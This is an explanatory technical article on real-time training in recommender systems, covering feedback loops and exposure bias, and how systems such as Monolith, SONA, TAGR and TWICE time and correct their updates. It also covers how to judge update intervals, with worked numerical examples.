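# Real-time training in recommender systems and what it shows about fast feedback loops

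## How a recommender learns from the clicks it causes

A recommender system is software that selects a few items to show a person from a collection too large to browse. It chooses the videos in a TikTok feed, the pins on a Pinterest home page, or the next track on a music service. To do this, it uses a statistical model that predicts how the person will respond to each item. The model is trained on records of earlier responses, and people could respond only to items that an earlier version of the system had shown them. This creates a feedback loop in which the model's predictions affect what users do, and their responses become the data used to update the model.

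Any recommender that retrains on its own logs has a feedback loop, whether it retrains twice a week or continuously. Continuous retraining makes the loop faster, and at some services a click now changes the live model within about an hour.

### From a candidate to a training example

According to TikTok, its recommender first retrieves a large number of eligible videos, called candidates. For each candidate, models predict how likely the user is to like, share, comment on or skip it, and how long they will watch. The system combines these predictions into one score, sorts the candidates by score, replaces videos that are too similar to their neighbours, and serves the top of the list. Each showing of an item to a user is called an impression.

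The user's response then goes into a log. For short video, *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) represents each logged impression with five entries: the user, the video, the context, the video's length and the time watched. Someone also has to define success. On the service that *RECAP* (2026) studies, a view counts as a success if it lasts more than seven seconds or reaches the end of the video. A video that appeared in the feed but met neither condition counts as a failure. The log entry and its label make one training example.

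Suppose the model gave a video an 8 percent chance of a click. The usual penalty is −ln(0.08), about 2.5, if the user clicks, and −ln(0.92), about 0.08, if not, so a surprising click counts for far more than an expected non-click. Training moves each of the model's internal numbers, called weights, a little in the direction that would shrink the penalty. Some of these weights form embeddings, which are lists of numbers that the model learns for each user, item or other identifier. A click changes the embeddings for the user and video involved, but not those for other users and videos. It also changes the dense weights, which are the parameters of the neural network that all users and items share, so one person's click very slightly shifts the predictions for everyone else.

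Batch training uses stored past data, and the weights then stay fixed until the next run. Online training uses new events from a stream and continues while the model is in service. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system at ByteDance, the developer of TikTok, that starts with batch training and switches to online training after deployment.

Engineers often judge a ranking model by its AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen clicked example above a randomly chosen unclicked one. For example, if a model scores two clicked impressions at 0.30 and 0.10 and two unclicked ones at 0.20 and 0.05, it orders three of the four clicked-unclicked pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score doesn't change it.

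### Two rounds of the loop

The numbers in this example are invented. Two new videos, A and B, go up on the same morning. They are equally good, in that one viewer in ten would click on either. The system starts every new video at an estimated click rate of 10 percent, as though it had already received one click from ten impressions, and adds real clicks and impressions to those starting counts. Established videos competing for the same slots score 8 percent.

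Each new video gets ten trial impressions. A gets two clicks and B gets none. The difference is ordinary luck, since a video with a true click rate of one in ten gets no clicks from ten impressions about 35 percent of the time. After the next update, A ranks above the established videos and B ranks below them.

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 10% | 10% |
| Round 1: impressions | 10 | 10 |
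| Round 1: clicks | 2 | 0 |
| Score after the first update | 15% | 5% |
| Round 2: impressions | 200 | 0 |
| Round 2: clicks | 20 | 0 |
| Score after the second update | 10.5% | 5% |

A's score has returned almost to its true value, because 200 further impressions diluted the lucky start. B's score is half what it should be and stays there, because an item that nobody sees produces no data to correct it. With the same 200 impressions, B would also have drawn about 20 clicks, finished at 9.5 percent and kept its place in the feed. The log now holds 210 examples about A and 10 about B, and anyone who counted the clicks, 22 for A and none for B, would conclude that users preferred A.

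Production models are more sophisticated than this. TikTok lists a video's soundtrack, hashtags and length among its signals, so B's score could recover a little from what users do with similar videos, but the problem remains. *Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation* (2021) analyses a simplified system that suggests links in a network and retrains repeatedly on the results. Without a correction, items that already had a high chance of being seen take a growing share of the recommendations, even when the neglected items are relevant. The correction keeps relevant items in the recommendations.

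The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) uses the term exposure bias for the problem that users see only part of the catalogue, so a missing click does not always mean that the user disliked the item. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) cites earlier work in which the bias also arose from competition, when some items tended to appear beside popular alternatives and others beside unpopular ones.

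Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, call the wider problem algorithmic confounding. Logged behaviour reflects both what users prefer and what an earlier algorithm showed them, and nobody can tell from the log alone how much each contributed. This distorts testing as well as training. Chaney and colleagues point out that a test on confounded data favours whichever new model most resembles the old one. Scoring video B correctly would barely improve a model's test results, because B hardly appears in the data.

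*TransAct* (Xia, Badani and colleagues, 2023), an account of Pinterest's home-page ranker, describes how the company deals with part of this problem. Pinterest shuffles the order of the pins in a very small share of sessions and runs its offline tests only on those sessions. Shuffling removes the advantage of a high position on the page but does not help pins that never reached the page.

### Fresh inputs and fresh weights

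Rankers take a user's recent history as an input, much as they take the language of the phone, so the feed can change while the model's weights stay the same. Someone who watches three football clips and then finds the feed full of football will probably say that the app has learned, even if the model hasn't changed.

*Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback* (2021) describes two ways for a system to respond to a view. It can store a learned embedding for each user and retrain it after every interaction, or it can recompute the user's embedding from past behaviour, for example by averaging the embeddings of all the videos they have watched. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each video's embedding has two entries, one for cooking and one for football. A user who has watched three cooking videos, each at (1, 0), has an average of (1, 0). To score a football video at (0, 1), the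 system multiplies the user's average and the video's embedding entry by entry and adds the results, which gives 0. After the user watches one football video, their average becomes (0.75, 0.25), and the next football video scores 0.25. The feed changes within seconds without the system retraining any learned values.

In the version of Pinterest's home page that Xia and colleagues describe, the ranker receives each user's latest 100 actions as live input, but the company retrains its weights from scratch only twice a week. In a live test, adding that input raised the number of pins people saved by 11 percent. Later systems have kept this design. *TransAct V2* (2025) combines live actions with a lifelong history, and *Beyond Item IDs* (2026) describes a similar split on a short-video platform with billions of users.

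The live input also reduced the number of broad interests represented in each user's feed by 2 to 3 percent. The engineers then hid a random stretch of the most recent actions, up to 24 hours' worth, during training, which cut the drop to about 1 percent. So a feed can narrow toward someone's latest clicks without any change to the model's weights, and a narrowing feed is poor evidence of fast retraining.

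Weights change more slowly, at a pace that varies widely between systems. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) describes small local adjustments within the hour, a full set of new weights every hour, and complete retraining over days or weeks. Monolith sends out changed embeddings at intervals of minutes and dense weights once a day.

Two measures of this pace are easy to confuse. The update interval is the time between deliveries of new weights to the serving system. The output-to-weight lag is the time from when a recommendation is shown to when weights trained on the user's response are serving users. Yandex Music delivers new weights every 10 minutes, according to *Sona Technical Report* (2026), but the median time from a user's event to a live model trained on it is 45 minutes, and one event in a hundred takes more than an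 hour. Some of the difference is deliberate, because the pipeline waits at least 15 minutes to group a listener's events into a session before turning them into training examples. These times are measured from the user's event, so the full output-to-weight lag also includes the time the listener took to respond.

These figures roughly indicate what causes a change that a user notices. If a Yandex Music stream starts playing different music two minutes after a skip, weights trained on that skip cannot be the cause, because the skip is still in the session window. The more likely cause is the live profile, which covers the last 72 hours and which the same system fills directly from the event stream.

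The two routes can also carry the same information. Under online training, a user's newest interests enter both the learned user embedding and the list of recent items (*Methodologies for Improving Modern Industrial Recommender Systems*, 2023). But the evidence is that fresh inputs don't make fresh weights redundant. In *X-split Argus* (2026), Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues fixed the weights of an advertising ranker, kept every user's history up to date, and tested the ranker zero to four days after the end of its training data. In the main comparison, the ranker had cut a standard measure of prediction error by about 0.8 percent against the production system. With fixed weights, that kind of advantage shrank by roughly 0.05 percentage points a day. At Pinterest, too, the gain from live input faded over two weeks when the engineers didn't update the weights.

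It is less clear how the two kinds of staleness compare. Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking*, measured both on Yandex's search advertising. Using a stored summary of the user's history that was five days out of date reduced the model's gain by 0.38 points, while using weights that were six months old reduced it by 3.40 points. They conclude that regular retraining matters much more than aggressive refreshing of the summaries, but six months is about 36 times as long as five days. The average loss per day was about 0.08 points for the old summary and 0.02 for the old weights, so these numbers do not show that a day's delay in the weights does more harm than a day's delay in the inputs.

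Users' tastes and habits may also change, partly because of what the feed has shown them. This change is probably slower than either of the technical processes, but its speed is unknown because platforms log behaviour, which can change while tastes stay the same. Liu and colleagues justify frequent updates by saying that a person interested in one topic may turn to another within a minute. Chaney and colleagues suggest that recommenders may change what people do without changing their underlying preferences, especially over short periods. Both could be right, since a passing mood is different from a settled taste. But neither claim is a finding, and the simulations by Chaney and colleagues can't test theirs because they give users fixed preferences by design.

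### Three questions about the loop

Arguments about real-time training tend to run three questions together, and each needs its own comparison.

- Do faster updates improve prediction? To find out, engineers compare the accuracy of models with older and newer weights on the same traffic.
- Does retraining amplify the model's influence on what people see and do? That takes a system that retrains on its own logs and a copy that never retrains.
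- Does the speed of retraining make the amplification worse? Here both systems have to retrain, at different intervals, with everything else equal.

The answer to the first question can be good even when the answer to the second is bad. A model that keeps steering users towards certain videos and retraining on the result may predict their clicks very well.

Answering yes to the second question doesn't answer the third either. A service that delivers new weights every 10 minutes goes through 144 rounds a day, compared with one for a daily service, but each round uses only about 1/144 of the day's impressions. Faster rounds could shut out a video like B on less evidence, but they could also catch a poor video with a lucky start before it had taken up many impressions.

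## Tracing and timing the path from a click to changed weights

The delay between a recommendation and the resulting change in the model's weights has several parts. The user takes time to respond, and the system waits to see whether a response will come. Software then pairs the response with a record of the model's inputs at the time of the recommendation. Training adjusts the weights, and the system copies the new weights to the machines that rank items for users. Most published accounts give a figure for only one or two of these stages, usually the update interval. ByteDance's Monolith is a good example to follow because its engineers described nearly every stage, although they never timed the whole path.

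### From two queues to one training example

When Monolith answers a request, it already has the features, the inputs the model used to score each item. The user's response comes later and by a different route, so Liu and colleagues keep two queues, one for features and one for user actions such as clicks and likes. A program called the joiner reads both queues and attaches each action to the features of the request that led to it. Because records can arrive in any order, the joiner matches them using a unique key for each request, which appears in both queues.

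If a user clicks twenty seconds after seeing an item, the joiner finds the matching features in memory and writes a finished training example to a third queue. Several days of features would not fit in memory at this scale, so Monolith moves older ones to a store on disk. If the user buys the item three days later, the joiner checks memory first, then finds the features on disk and can still create a training example.

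Online training reads examples directly from the third queue. A separate job copies the examples to long-term storage, where engineers can use them for batch training after they change the model's design.

Because most impressions get no click, unclicked examples can dominate the training data. Monolith therefore discards some of them, a step called negative sampling. This makes clicks look more common than they are. Suppose 10 of 1,000 impressions lead to clicks and the system keeps one unclicked example in ten. The training data then hold 10 clicks and 99 non-clicks, so the model learns a click rate of about 9 percent instead of 1 percent.

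Monolith repairs this at serving time with a log-odds correction. The odds of a click are its probability divided by the probability of no click. Keeping only a fraction r of the non-clicks multiplies the odds by 1/r, so the serving system adds ln r to their logarithm:

ln(corrected odds) = ln(learned odds) + ln r

In the example, r is 0.1 and the learned odds are 10 to 99. The correction turns them into 10 to 990, which is a probability of 1 percent. If r is the same for every example, the correction doesn't change the order of the items, but the size of the prediction matters wherever a system combines several predictions into one score or multiplies a click rate by an advertiser's bid.

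### What changes every few minutes

Monolith keeps two copies of the weights on machines called parameter servers. Training updates the copy on the training servers, and the system uses the copy on the serving servers to rank items for users. A click affects other people's recommendations only once the resulting weight changes reach the serving servers.

Monolith sends the serving machines only the embeddings that have changed since the last delivery. It tracks their identifiers in a set of "touched keys" and sends the updates at intervals of minutes, while the serving machines keep working. Embeddings make up most of the model's size, but only a small share of them change in any short period. Sending the whole model each time would not work, because the serving machines would need room for the old and new versions at once, and Liu and colleagues put their production models at several terabytes.

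To illustrate the saving, Liu and colleagues suppose that training changes the embeddings of 100,000 identifiers in a minute, and that each embedding is a list of 1,024 numbers. At 4 bytes per number, each embedding takes up about 4 KB, so the system would send about 400 MB a minute. At that rate, sending a terabyte would take about 42 hours.

The dense weights are copied to the serving model only once a day, when traffic is lowest, so the model combines embeddings that are minutes old with dense weights that may be a day old. Liu and colleagues explain that dense weights change much more slowly than embeddings because they accumulate small adjustments from an enormous number of examples. The engineers noticed no obvious loss from the mismatch in age, but they give no figures.

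So "real-time training" describes only part of this model. When someone clicks a video at nine in the morning, the video's embedding can change within minutes, which affects its score for every user. Any changes the click makes to the shared network arrive only with the nightly delivery. The lucky early clicks that lifted video A in the earlier example would act through the faster embedding updates.

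A new video may not have its own embedding yet. To save memory, Monolith gives an identifier an embedding only after it has appeared a minimum number of times, which engineers set for each model. Liu and colleagues argue that rare identifiers have little effect on the results. That may be right for average accuracy, since rare items make up little of the test data. But for a video like B, with only ten impressions, whether the model learned anything specific to it could depend on the threshold.

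None of this gives Monolith's full lag. Liu and colleagues don't report how long an example spends in the joiner or in training, or how long the joiner waits for a click before it records a non-click.

The paper also doesn't show that TikTok runs on Monolith. Liu and colleagues never mention TikTok. The only product they name is BytePlus Recommend, a recommendation service that ByteDance sells to other businesses, and they report a live test on an advertising model without naming the app. TikTok may well use Monolith or something similar, since ByteDance built both, but that is a guess. The evidence about TikTok's inputs is firmer. *USDB* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that ByteDance has used since 2024 to store users' histories for TikTok and for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart.

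### Where SONA's 45 minutes go

Yandex has published the measurement that is missing for Monolith. SONA, the Yandex Music recommender, has 10-minute deliveries and a median lag of 45 minutes. When its engineers described it in August 2026, they had tested it on smart speakers with 15 percent of users but had not yet given it full traffic.

According to the *Sona Technical Report*, the 15-minute session window and the delivery schedule account for most of the median lag. The trainer uploads new weights every 10 minutes, and the serving machines fetch them every 10 minutes. If the two schedules are independent, an update waits about 5 minutes on average for each, or 10 minutes in total. That leaves roughly 20 minutes for processing events, training and uploading. Reading an example from the message queue takes only seconds, so the queue is not the bottleneck.

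On these assumptions, halving the update interval to 5 minutes would cut only about 5 minutes from the median lag of 45 minutes. The 99th-percentile lag is 60 minutes, only a third longer than the median, which suggests that most of the delay comes from steps every event goes through rather than from occasional slowdowns.

An update can also take longer to produce than the interval between updates. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) describes a recommender with the same kind of design. New weights arrive every 10 minutes, but each update takes tens of minutes to produce, so the updates must overlap. The served model has typically learned from events less than an hour old.

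SONA's 45 minutes also cover only part of what the model learns. The part of SONA that generates candidate tracks trains on the tracks that listeners engaged with. The part that ranks them trains by copying the scores of a larger model, called the teacher. Yandex first trained the teacher on a year of listening and loads a refreshed version into the training system every 24 hours.

This means a skip takes longer than a like to affect the weights. The candidate generator can train on a liked track as something to recommend within the hour, but it never does so with a skipped track. The ranking part learns how bad a skip is only from the teacher. SONA may therefore learn faster from its successes than from its mistakes, although Yandex has not measured the difference.

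### Reconstructing what the model saw

Whenever SONA serves a request, it records the request's identifier and the point at which the listener's history ended. The 15-minute window for collecting responses also gives that record time to arrive. The training system then calls the serving software to rebuild the model's input from stored history, up to the recorded point.

Suppose that at noon SONA plays a jazz track to someone who has listened only to rock. The listener likes it and plays three more jazz tracks by 12:40. If the training system used the listener's history from 12:40, the example would show a jazz listener enjoying jazz. The model would learn from information it didn't have at noon, and it wouldn't learn that this rock listener was open to jazz.

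Zhu and colleagues at ByteDance say they often see models with better AUC in offline tests do worse in live ones, and they name mismatched histories as a primary cause. Late records make the mismatch harder to prevent. Suppose a listener skips a song at 11:58, but a poor phone connection delays the record until 12:03. A training system that selects every event that happened before noon would include the skip, even though the model choosing a song at noon did not have its record. ByteDance's storage system therefore tracks both when an event happened and when its record arrived. It removes events whose records had not arrived by the time of the request, then selects the most recent of those left. SONA records a cutoff time, which on its own would not exclude the late skip.

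Saving the full history with every request would avoid the problem, but it has become too expensive. ByteDance's models read about 50 past actions per user in 2023 and about 100,000 in 2025. The company now saves only the most recent part of the history with each request and rebuilds the rest.

SONA also filters its examples before training. It removes traffic that looks like bots or fraud, users with very short histories, and anything served by probe or evaluation models, which are experimental versions that run alongside the main one. If examples from those models stayed in, the main model would learn from behaviour that a different model had caused, and experiments would affect the system they were meant to test. The Yandex team says it excludes this traffic because it would otherwise close a feedback loop with the training data. The filter keeps people's responses to the deployed model's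 own choices, so the main loop remains intact.

### A reward model on the same stream

SONA's teacher changes once a day, but at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, the model that guides the recommender learns continuously from the same data stream as the recommender. *TAGR* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that picks advertisements for live shopping broadcasts. A generator model proposes advertisements, and a reward model estimates how likely the user is to enter the broadcast and how much revenue the impression would bring.

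In most training steps, the generator learns to predict which broadcast the user went on to visit. Every 200 steps by default, it proposes 20 candidates for each request, and the reward model scores them. Training then makes the candidates that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If three candidates scored 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the average would be 0.5, so only the last would become more likely. Kuaishou also rewards candidates that resemble the user's next real action, to stop the generator from drifting away from what users do. That reward has a weight of 0.1, compared with 1 for the reward model's scores.

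One visit to a broadcast can therefore change the generator in two ways. The visit serves as an example to imitate, and it also changes the reward model, which then changes how the generator values other advertisements, including some the user never saw. The reward model learns the revenue part of the reward from scores that another model predicts in a later ranking stage, not from users.

If the reward model overrates a kind of advertisement, the generator will show more of them, and people's responses can correct the mistake. If it underrates a kind, the generator will show fewer of them, leaving fewer responses to correct the mistake. This is the same problem as video B's, but with a second model involved. Ye and colleagues don't test for it directly, but they report that the system reached more small and mid-sized advertisers and that revenue from newly started broadcasts rose by 18.4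 percent, which counts against the problem being severe.

In a test of several weeks on 10 percent of traffic, the whole system raised advertising revenue by 16.1 percent over Kuaishou's older one. Without the reward steps, the gain was 13.5 percent. When Ye and colleagues ran the reward steps continuously, the user's actual next broadcast appeared among the model's top 128 suggestions in 74.7 percent of cases, compared with 77.2 percent when they alternated reward steps with ordinary training. Training the continuous version also took three times the resources. This comparison concerns the mix of training steps and doesn't show that delivering weights less often would be better.

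Part of TAGR's freshness involves no training. Each broadcast has a short code that represents what is on sale and how the host is presenting it. Kuaishou recalculates these codes every one to five minutes, so the generator can start finding a broadcast for different users while its weights stay the same. The weights themselves reach the serving machines "periodically", and Ye and colleagues don't say how often.

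### Responses that arrive late

A system can record a click when it happens, but it has to wait before it can assume that an impression got no click. If it counts an impression as a non-click after one minute and the user clicks after five, the training example is a false negative. A longer wait produces fewer false negatives but adds to the lag.

Ktena, Myana and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, report that a click on a Twitter advertisement could come a minute, an hour or even a day after the advertisement appeared. Their internal results suggested that delaying the model's updates by even five minutes could be very damaging, although they give no numbers. Twitter's engineers therefore added every impression to the training data immediately as a non-click, and if a click came later, they added the impression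 again as a click. They released a new version of the model every 10 minutes.

This method makes the learned click rate too low, but by a predictable amount. Let p be the true probability of a click, and let b be the share of clicks in the training data. Each impression contributes one non-click and, on average, p clicks, so:

b = p / (1 + p)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = b / (1 − b)

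If 100 impressions eventually lead to 20 clicks, the training data hold 100 non-clicks and 20 clicks, so b is 20/120, or 16.7 percent. The correction gives 0.167/0.833, or 20 percent, which is the true click rate.

In a one-week live test, the corrected model earned 54 percent more revenue per thousand requests than an uncorrected model. The uncorrected model was a weak baseline because it treated every false negative as a real negative. The test also did not account for limits on advertisers' budgets. Each version served only 1 percent of traffic, so it trained mostly on responses to the main production model's choices. The test is therefore good evidence that the labels needed correcting, but it shows little about how a model would perform if it learned mainly from responses to its own choices.

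The formula also works only after the clicks have arrived. Suppose only 5 of a new advertisement's 20 eventual clicks have come in so far. The data hold 100 non-clicks and 5 clicks, and the corrected estimate is 5 percent instead of 20. With frequent deliveries, that low estimate soon affects what people see. Items that people respond to slowly would look worse than items that get quick clicks, and could lose the impressions they need to recover. Ktena and colleagues recognise that the false negatives always come first, and leave a time-dependent correction to future work.

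Purchases can take much longer than clicks. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, predict whether a click on an advertisement at Kuaishou will lead to a purchase or another valuable action, called a conversion, within 30 days. Waiting 30 days for every label would leave the model far out of date. By default, the system waits one hour, notes whether a conversion has happened, and uses this relationship:

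one-hour conversion rate = 30-day conversion rate × share of those conversions that arrive within an hour

Suppose 2 percent of clicks on advertisement X lead to a conversion within 30 days, and 40 percent of those conversions come in the first hour. For advertisement Y, the 30-day rate is 0.8 percent, but every conversion comes in the first hour. After an hour, both have a conversion rate of 0.8 percent, although X's 30-day rate is two and a half times Y's. Li and colleagues therefore train a small additional model on how long conversions take, using late conversions as they arrive. The main model can then learn the 30-day rate from one-hour labels.

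Changes in traffic complicate this. Suppose half of all conversions happen on the day of the click and half the next day. Yesterday's clicks will produce 100 conversions, and today's clicks, after a jump in traffic, will produce 300. Today the company sees 150 same-day conversions and 50 from yesterday's clicks, so 75 percent of conversions seem to happen on the day of the click. TWICE accounts for the number expected from each day's clicks, and since 150 is half of 300 and 50 is half of 100, it recovers the correct share of 50 percent.

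The expected numbers come from the model's own earlier predictions, so errors can pass from one round of training to the next. Li and colleagues say the method is exact only if those predictions are right on average and the pattern of delays is stable within each group of advertisements. When they used plain click counts instead of the predictions, AUC on Kuaishou's data fell from 0.9185 to 0.9167, still better than the 0.9158 they got without adjusting for traffic.

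With this correction, waiting longer helped little. Li and colleagues varied the wait from 1 to 24 hours on a public advertising dataset. At every setting, TWICE achieved between 89.6 and 91.0 percent of the reduction in prediction error that complete labels would have brought. In an eight-day live test, TWICE raised conversions by 2.1 percent and revenue by 1.9 percent. These gains are much smaller than Twitter's, but the model it replaced already corrected for delays. The company has since moved all its traffic to TWICE.

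*Multi-Objective Ranking for Live-Streaming* (2026) describes a different solution that divides the work between two models. One trains on viewers' immediate actions and stays up to date. The other trains on whether a viewer chatted, followed the channel or spent money over several days, so its labels are more complete but arrive later.

### Update intervals and lags compared

Of the companies in the table below, only Yandex gives a measured distribution for the whole path from a user's event to the serving model. For two other systems, published timings for parts of the path allow a rough estimate. *TWIN* (2023), an account of an earlier Kuaishou ranker, reports that user events reach training in less than 8 minutes and that new weights go out every 5 minutes. The total is therefore at most about 13 minutes, plus the time for training and copying. TWICE labels a click after an hour, and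 the next update starts up to an hour later. Preparing the data and training then take 29 minutes, so about 1.5 to 2.5 hours pass before the weights reach the serving machines.

For comparison, *TubiFM* (2026) describes a video-streaming recommender that retrains once a day. Like SONA's figures, all the lags in the table exclude the time the user took to respond.

| System | Source | What is updated | Update interval | Measured lag from user event to serving |
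|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monolith, ByteDance | Liu and colleagues | Embeddings changed since the last delivery | Minutes | Unknown |
| Monolith, ByteDance | Liu and colleagues | Dense weights | 1 day | Unknown |
| SONA, Yandex Music | *Sona Technical Report* | Served model | 10 minutes | 45 minutes at the median, 60 minutes at the 99th percentile |
| SONA, Yandex Music | *Sona Technical Report* | Teacher, used only in training | 24 hours | Unknown |
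| Gryphon-v2 | *Gryphon-v2* | Served model | 10 minutes | Typically under 1 hour; no distribution given |
| TAGR, Kuaishou | Ye and colleagues | Generator and reward model | Unknown | Unknown |
| TAGR, Kuaishou | Ye and colleagues | Codes for live broadcasts, not weights | 1–5 minutes | Not applicable |
| TWIN, Kuaishou | *TWIN* | Ranking model | 5 minutes | Unknown |
| TWICE, Kuaishou | Li and colleagues | Conversion model | 1 hour | Unknown |
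| Twitter advertising, 2019 | Ktena and colleagues | Click model | 10 minutes | Unknown |
| TubiFM | *TubiFM* | Ranking model | 1 day | Unknown |

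## Choosing an update interval and checking what it gains

Update intervals in published systems range from about 15 seconds to several days. Companies shorten them because a click model loses accuracy as its weights age. The evidence that fresher weights predict better is fairly strong, but there is weaker evidence on how much each further reduction in the interval improves predictions. Most of the evidence also does not cover what happens when the model influences its own test data.

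### Early results from advertising

McMahan, Holt and colleagues (2013), in *Ad Click Prediction*, describe how Google predicted clicks on search ads. The predictions fed an auction that decided which ads appeared, in what order and at what price. Training took examples from a live stream and used each one once. In simplified form, the model predicted a click probability p, received the outcome y (1 for a click, 0 for none), and moved the weight of every feature present in the example by:

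step size × (y − p)

If the model predicted a 5 percent chance of a click, y − p was 0.95 when the user clicked and −0.05 when the user didn't. A click therefore moved the weights 19 times as far as a non-click.

Google's engineers tested the model on each example just before training on it, a method called progressive validation. This resembles live use, where a model has to predict before it learns the outcome. The engineers compared models only on the same data, because some traffic is harder to predict. Even a perfect model would average a penalty of 0.69 on ads with a 50 percent click rate, compared with 0.10 on ads with a 2 percent click rate.

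*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) reports an experiment in which Facebook's engineers trained a model on one day of data and tested it on each of the next six days. Accuracy fell as the gap grew, and they estimated that retraining daily instead of weekly would cut prediction error by about 1 percent. Combining decision trees with a simpler model, logistic regression, gave a larger gain, improving on either method alone by more than 3 percent. Good features also mattered more than fresh data.

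For example, when the Yandex advertising ranker's weights were fixed, its advantage shrank at a rate that would erase it in about 16 days. Ploshkin and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model every day on the latest three days of outcomes. The weights in service still lag one to two days behind events, and the engineers expect more frequent updates to help further.

### Monolith's test on stored logs

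These results favour daily updates over weekly ones. Liu and colleagues tested much shorter intervals, using seven days of public click logs from the advertising company Criteo. They trained a model on the first five days and split the last two days, in time order, into 10, 50 or 100 pieces. For each piece, they copied the latest training weights to the serving model and scored the piece before training on it. The batch model kept its weights from the first five days.

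| Update interval | Pieces | AUC with online training | AUC with batch training | Gain over the previous interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 hours | 10 | 79.66 | 79.42 | – |
| About 1 hour | 50 | 79.78 | 79.44 | 0.12 |
| About 30 minutes | 100 | 79.80 | 79.43 | 0.02 |

The AUC figures are percentages, so 79.80 means 0.7980. The last gain, 0.02 points, means the model correctly ordered two more of every 10,000 clicked-unclicked pairs. Updating every 5 hours gave about two-thirds of the 30-minute model's advantage over batch training, and updating every hour gave more than 90 percent.

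The gains shrink largely because there is less delay left to remove. The newest data behind the serving weights are on average about 2.5 hours old with a 5-hour interval, 30 minutes old with a 1-hour interval, and 15 minutes old with a 30-minute interval. Cutting the interval from 5 hours to 1 hour removed about two hours of delay and gained 0.12 points, or 0.06 per hour of delay removed. Cutting it to 30 minutes removed another 15 minutes and gained 0.02 points, or 0.08 per hour. Given the rounding, those rates are about the same. If they held for the last 15 minutes, instant delivery would add roughly another 0.02 points.

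The system in *Memory Layer* (2026) delivers changed embeddings in about 20 seconds, down from about five minutes. At the Criteo rate, that reduction would raise AUC by less than 0.01 points. A service where new items appear every minute could gain much more, but how much can't be estimated from two days of old advertising logs.

The simulation compares update intervals fairly, because all three runs trained on the same examples and differed only in when updates were delivered. The comparison with batch training is less reliable, because by the end the online model had trained on almost seven days of data and the batch model on five. Some of the online model's advantage may therefore come from having more data instead of newer data. Facebook's test avoided this problem by always training on a single day of data.

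The simulation also allowed no time for labels to arrive or for training to run, and it copied every weight at each delivery, whereas Monolith in production sends its dense weights only once a day. Liu and colleagues conclude that the interval should be as short as possible. Their simulation supports intervals as short as 30 minutes, and the minute-level deliveries they use in production are an extrapolation from the simulation and a live test.

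The same engineers found that Monolith could lose some recent learning with almost no loss of quality. The system backs up its training weights once a day, and if a machine fails, that machine's share of the weights goes back to the last backup. The engineers had expected to need more frequent backups.

They explain this with an example in which 1,000 machines hold the weights and each has a 0.01 percent chance of failing on a given day. One machine then fails about every ten days. With 15 million daily users spread evenly across the machines, each failure loses up to a day's feedback from 15,000 people. The example shows that occasionally losing up to a day's updates to a thousandth of the model does little damage, but not that the whole model can run on day-old weights without losing accuracy.

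### A much larger gain on live traffic

Liu and colleagues also compared online and batch training on a live ByteDance advertising model. Online training raised AUC by 14.0 to 18.1 percent on each of seven days, averaging 16 percent. The largest gain in the Criteo simulation was about 0.5 percent.

This figure is hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues don't give the AUC of either model, the number of users, the uncertainty, or the age of the batch model's weights. They also don't say whether the two versions trained on each other's traffic, which would make the comparison less clear, or whether clicks, revenue or anything else users might care about changed.

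The gap between the models also stayed oddly steady over the week, averaging 16.1 percent over the first three days and 16.6 percent over the last three. It should have widened more if the batch model had kept the same weights for all seven days. Perhaps the company retrained the batch model during the test, or it was already badly out of date at the start. New advertisements could account for a large and steady gap, because a batch model would have had little training data on any of them.

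There is a deeper problem with comparing live AUC figures. Each version chooses which advertisements to show, so the two versions face different tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models both predict click rates perfectly:

- Model 1 shows equal numbers of ads with click rates of 4 and 6 percent. The clicks are hard to tell from the non-clicks, and its AUC is 0.55.
- Model 2 shows equal numbers of ads with click rates of 1 and 9 percent. Its AUC is 0.71.

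Users click on 5 percent of impressions in both cases, and the two models predict equally well. Yet the second AUC is 29 percent higher than the first, a bigger difference than ByteDance reported. The bias can also lower a model's AUC, because if the model stops showing obviously poor ads, the remaining ads are harder to rank.

Google's rule of comparing models on exactly the same data would solve this. Engineers could have both models score a shared sample of impressions, ideally ones that neither model had chosen. Liu and colleagues don't say they did, so the 16 percent may reflect much better prediction, a different mix of ads, or some of each.

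Criteo's logs have the opposite limitation. They record how users responded to ads that another system chose, so the tested model's predictions couldn't change what users saw. The simulation is therefore a fair test of whether faster updates improve prediction. But because it has no feedback loop, it can't show whether retraining amplifies the model's influence, or whether a shorter interval makes that worse.

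AUC doesn't measure benefit to users in either setting, because a click on a misleading headline counts the same as a click on something useful. If a model learns within minutes that a misleading headline attracts clicks, its AUC goes up and it ranks the headline higher in the feed.

McMahan and colleagues described a version of this problem at Google in 2013. They corrected predictions that were too high or too low on average, but noted that because of the feedback loop they could not guarantee the effect in theory. For example, raising an ad's predicted click rate helps it win more auctions and reach different people, who may not click at the rate used to make the correction.

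### Training inside the serving machines

Much of the delay at large companies comes from moving weights between machines. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, from December 2025, presents LiveUpdate, a system that avoids much of this copying. One of its four developers works at ByteDance, and the team used ByteDance data.

In one ByteDance production model, training changed more than 10 percent of the embeddings in ten minutes. Sending 10 percent of a 200-terabyte model over a fast network link takes more than 26 minutes, so changes would pile up faster than the link could carry them. The processors in ByteDance's serving machines, which rank items for users, were never more than about 20 percent busy. LiveUpdate uses that spare capacity to train on the latest few minutes of requests and responses.

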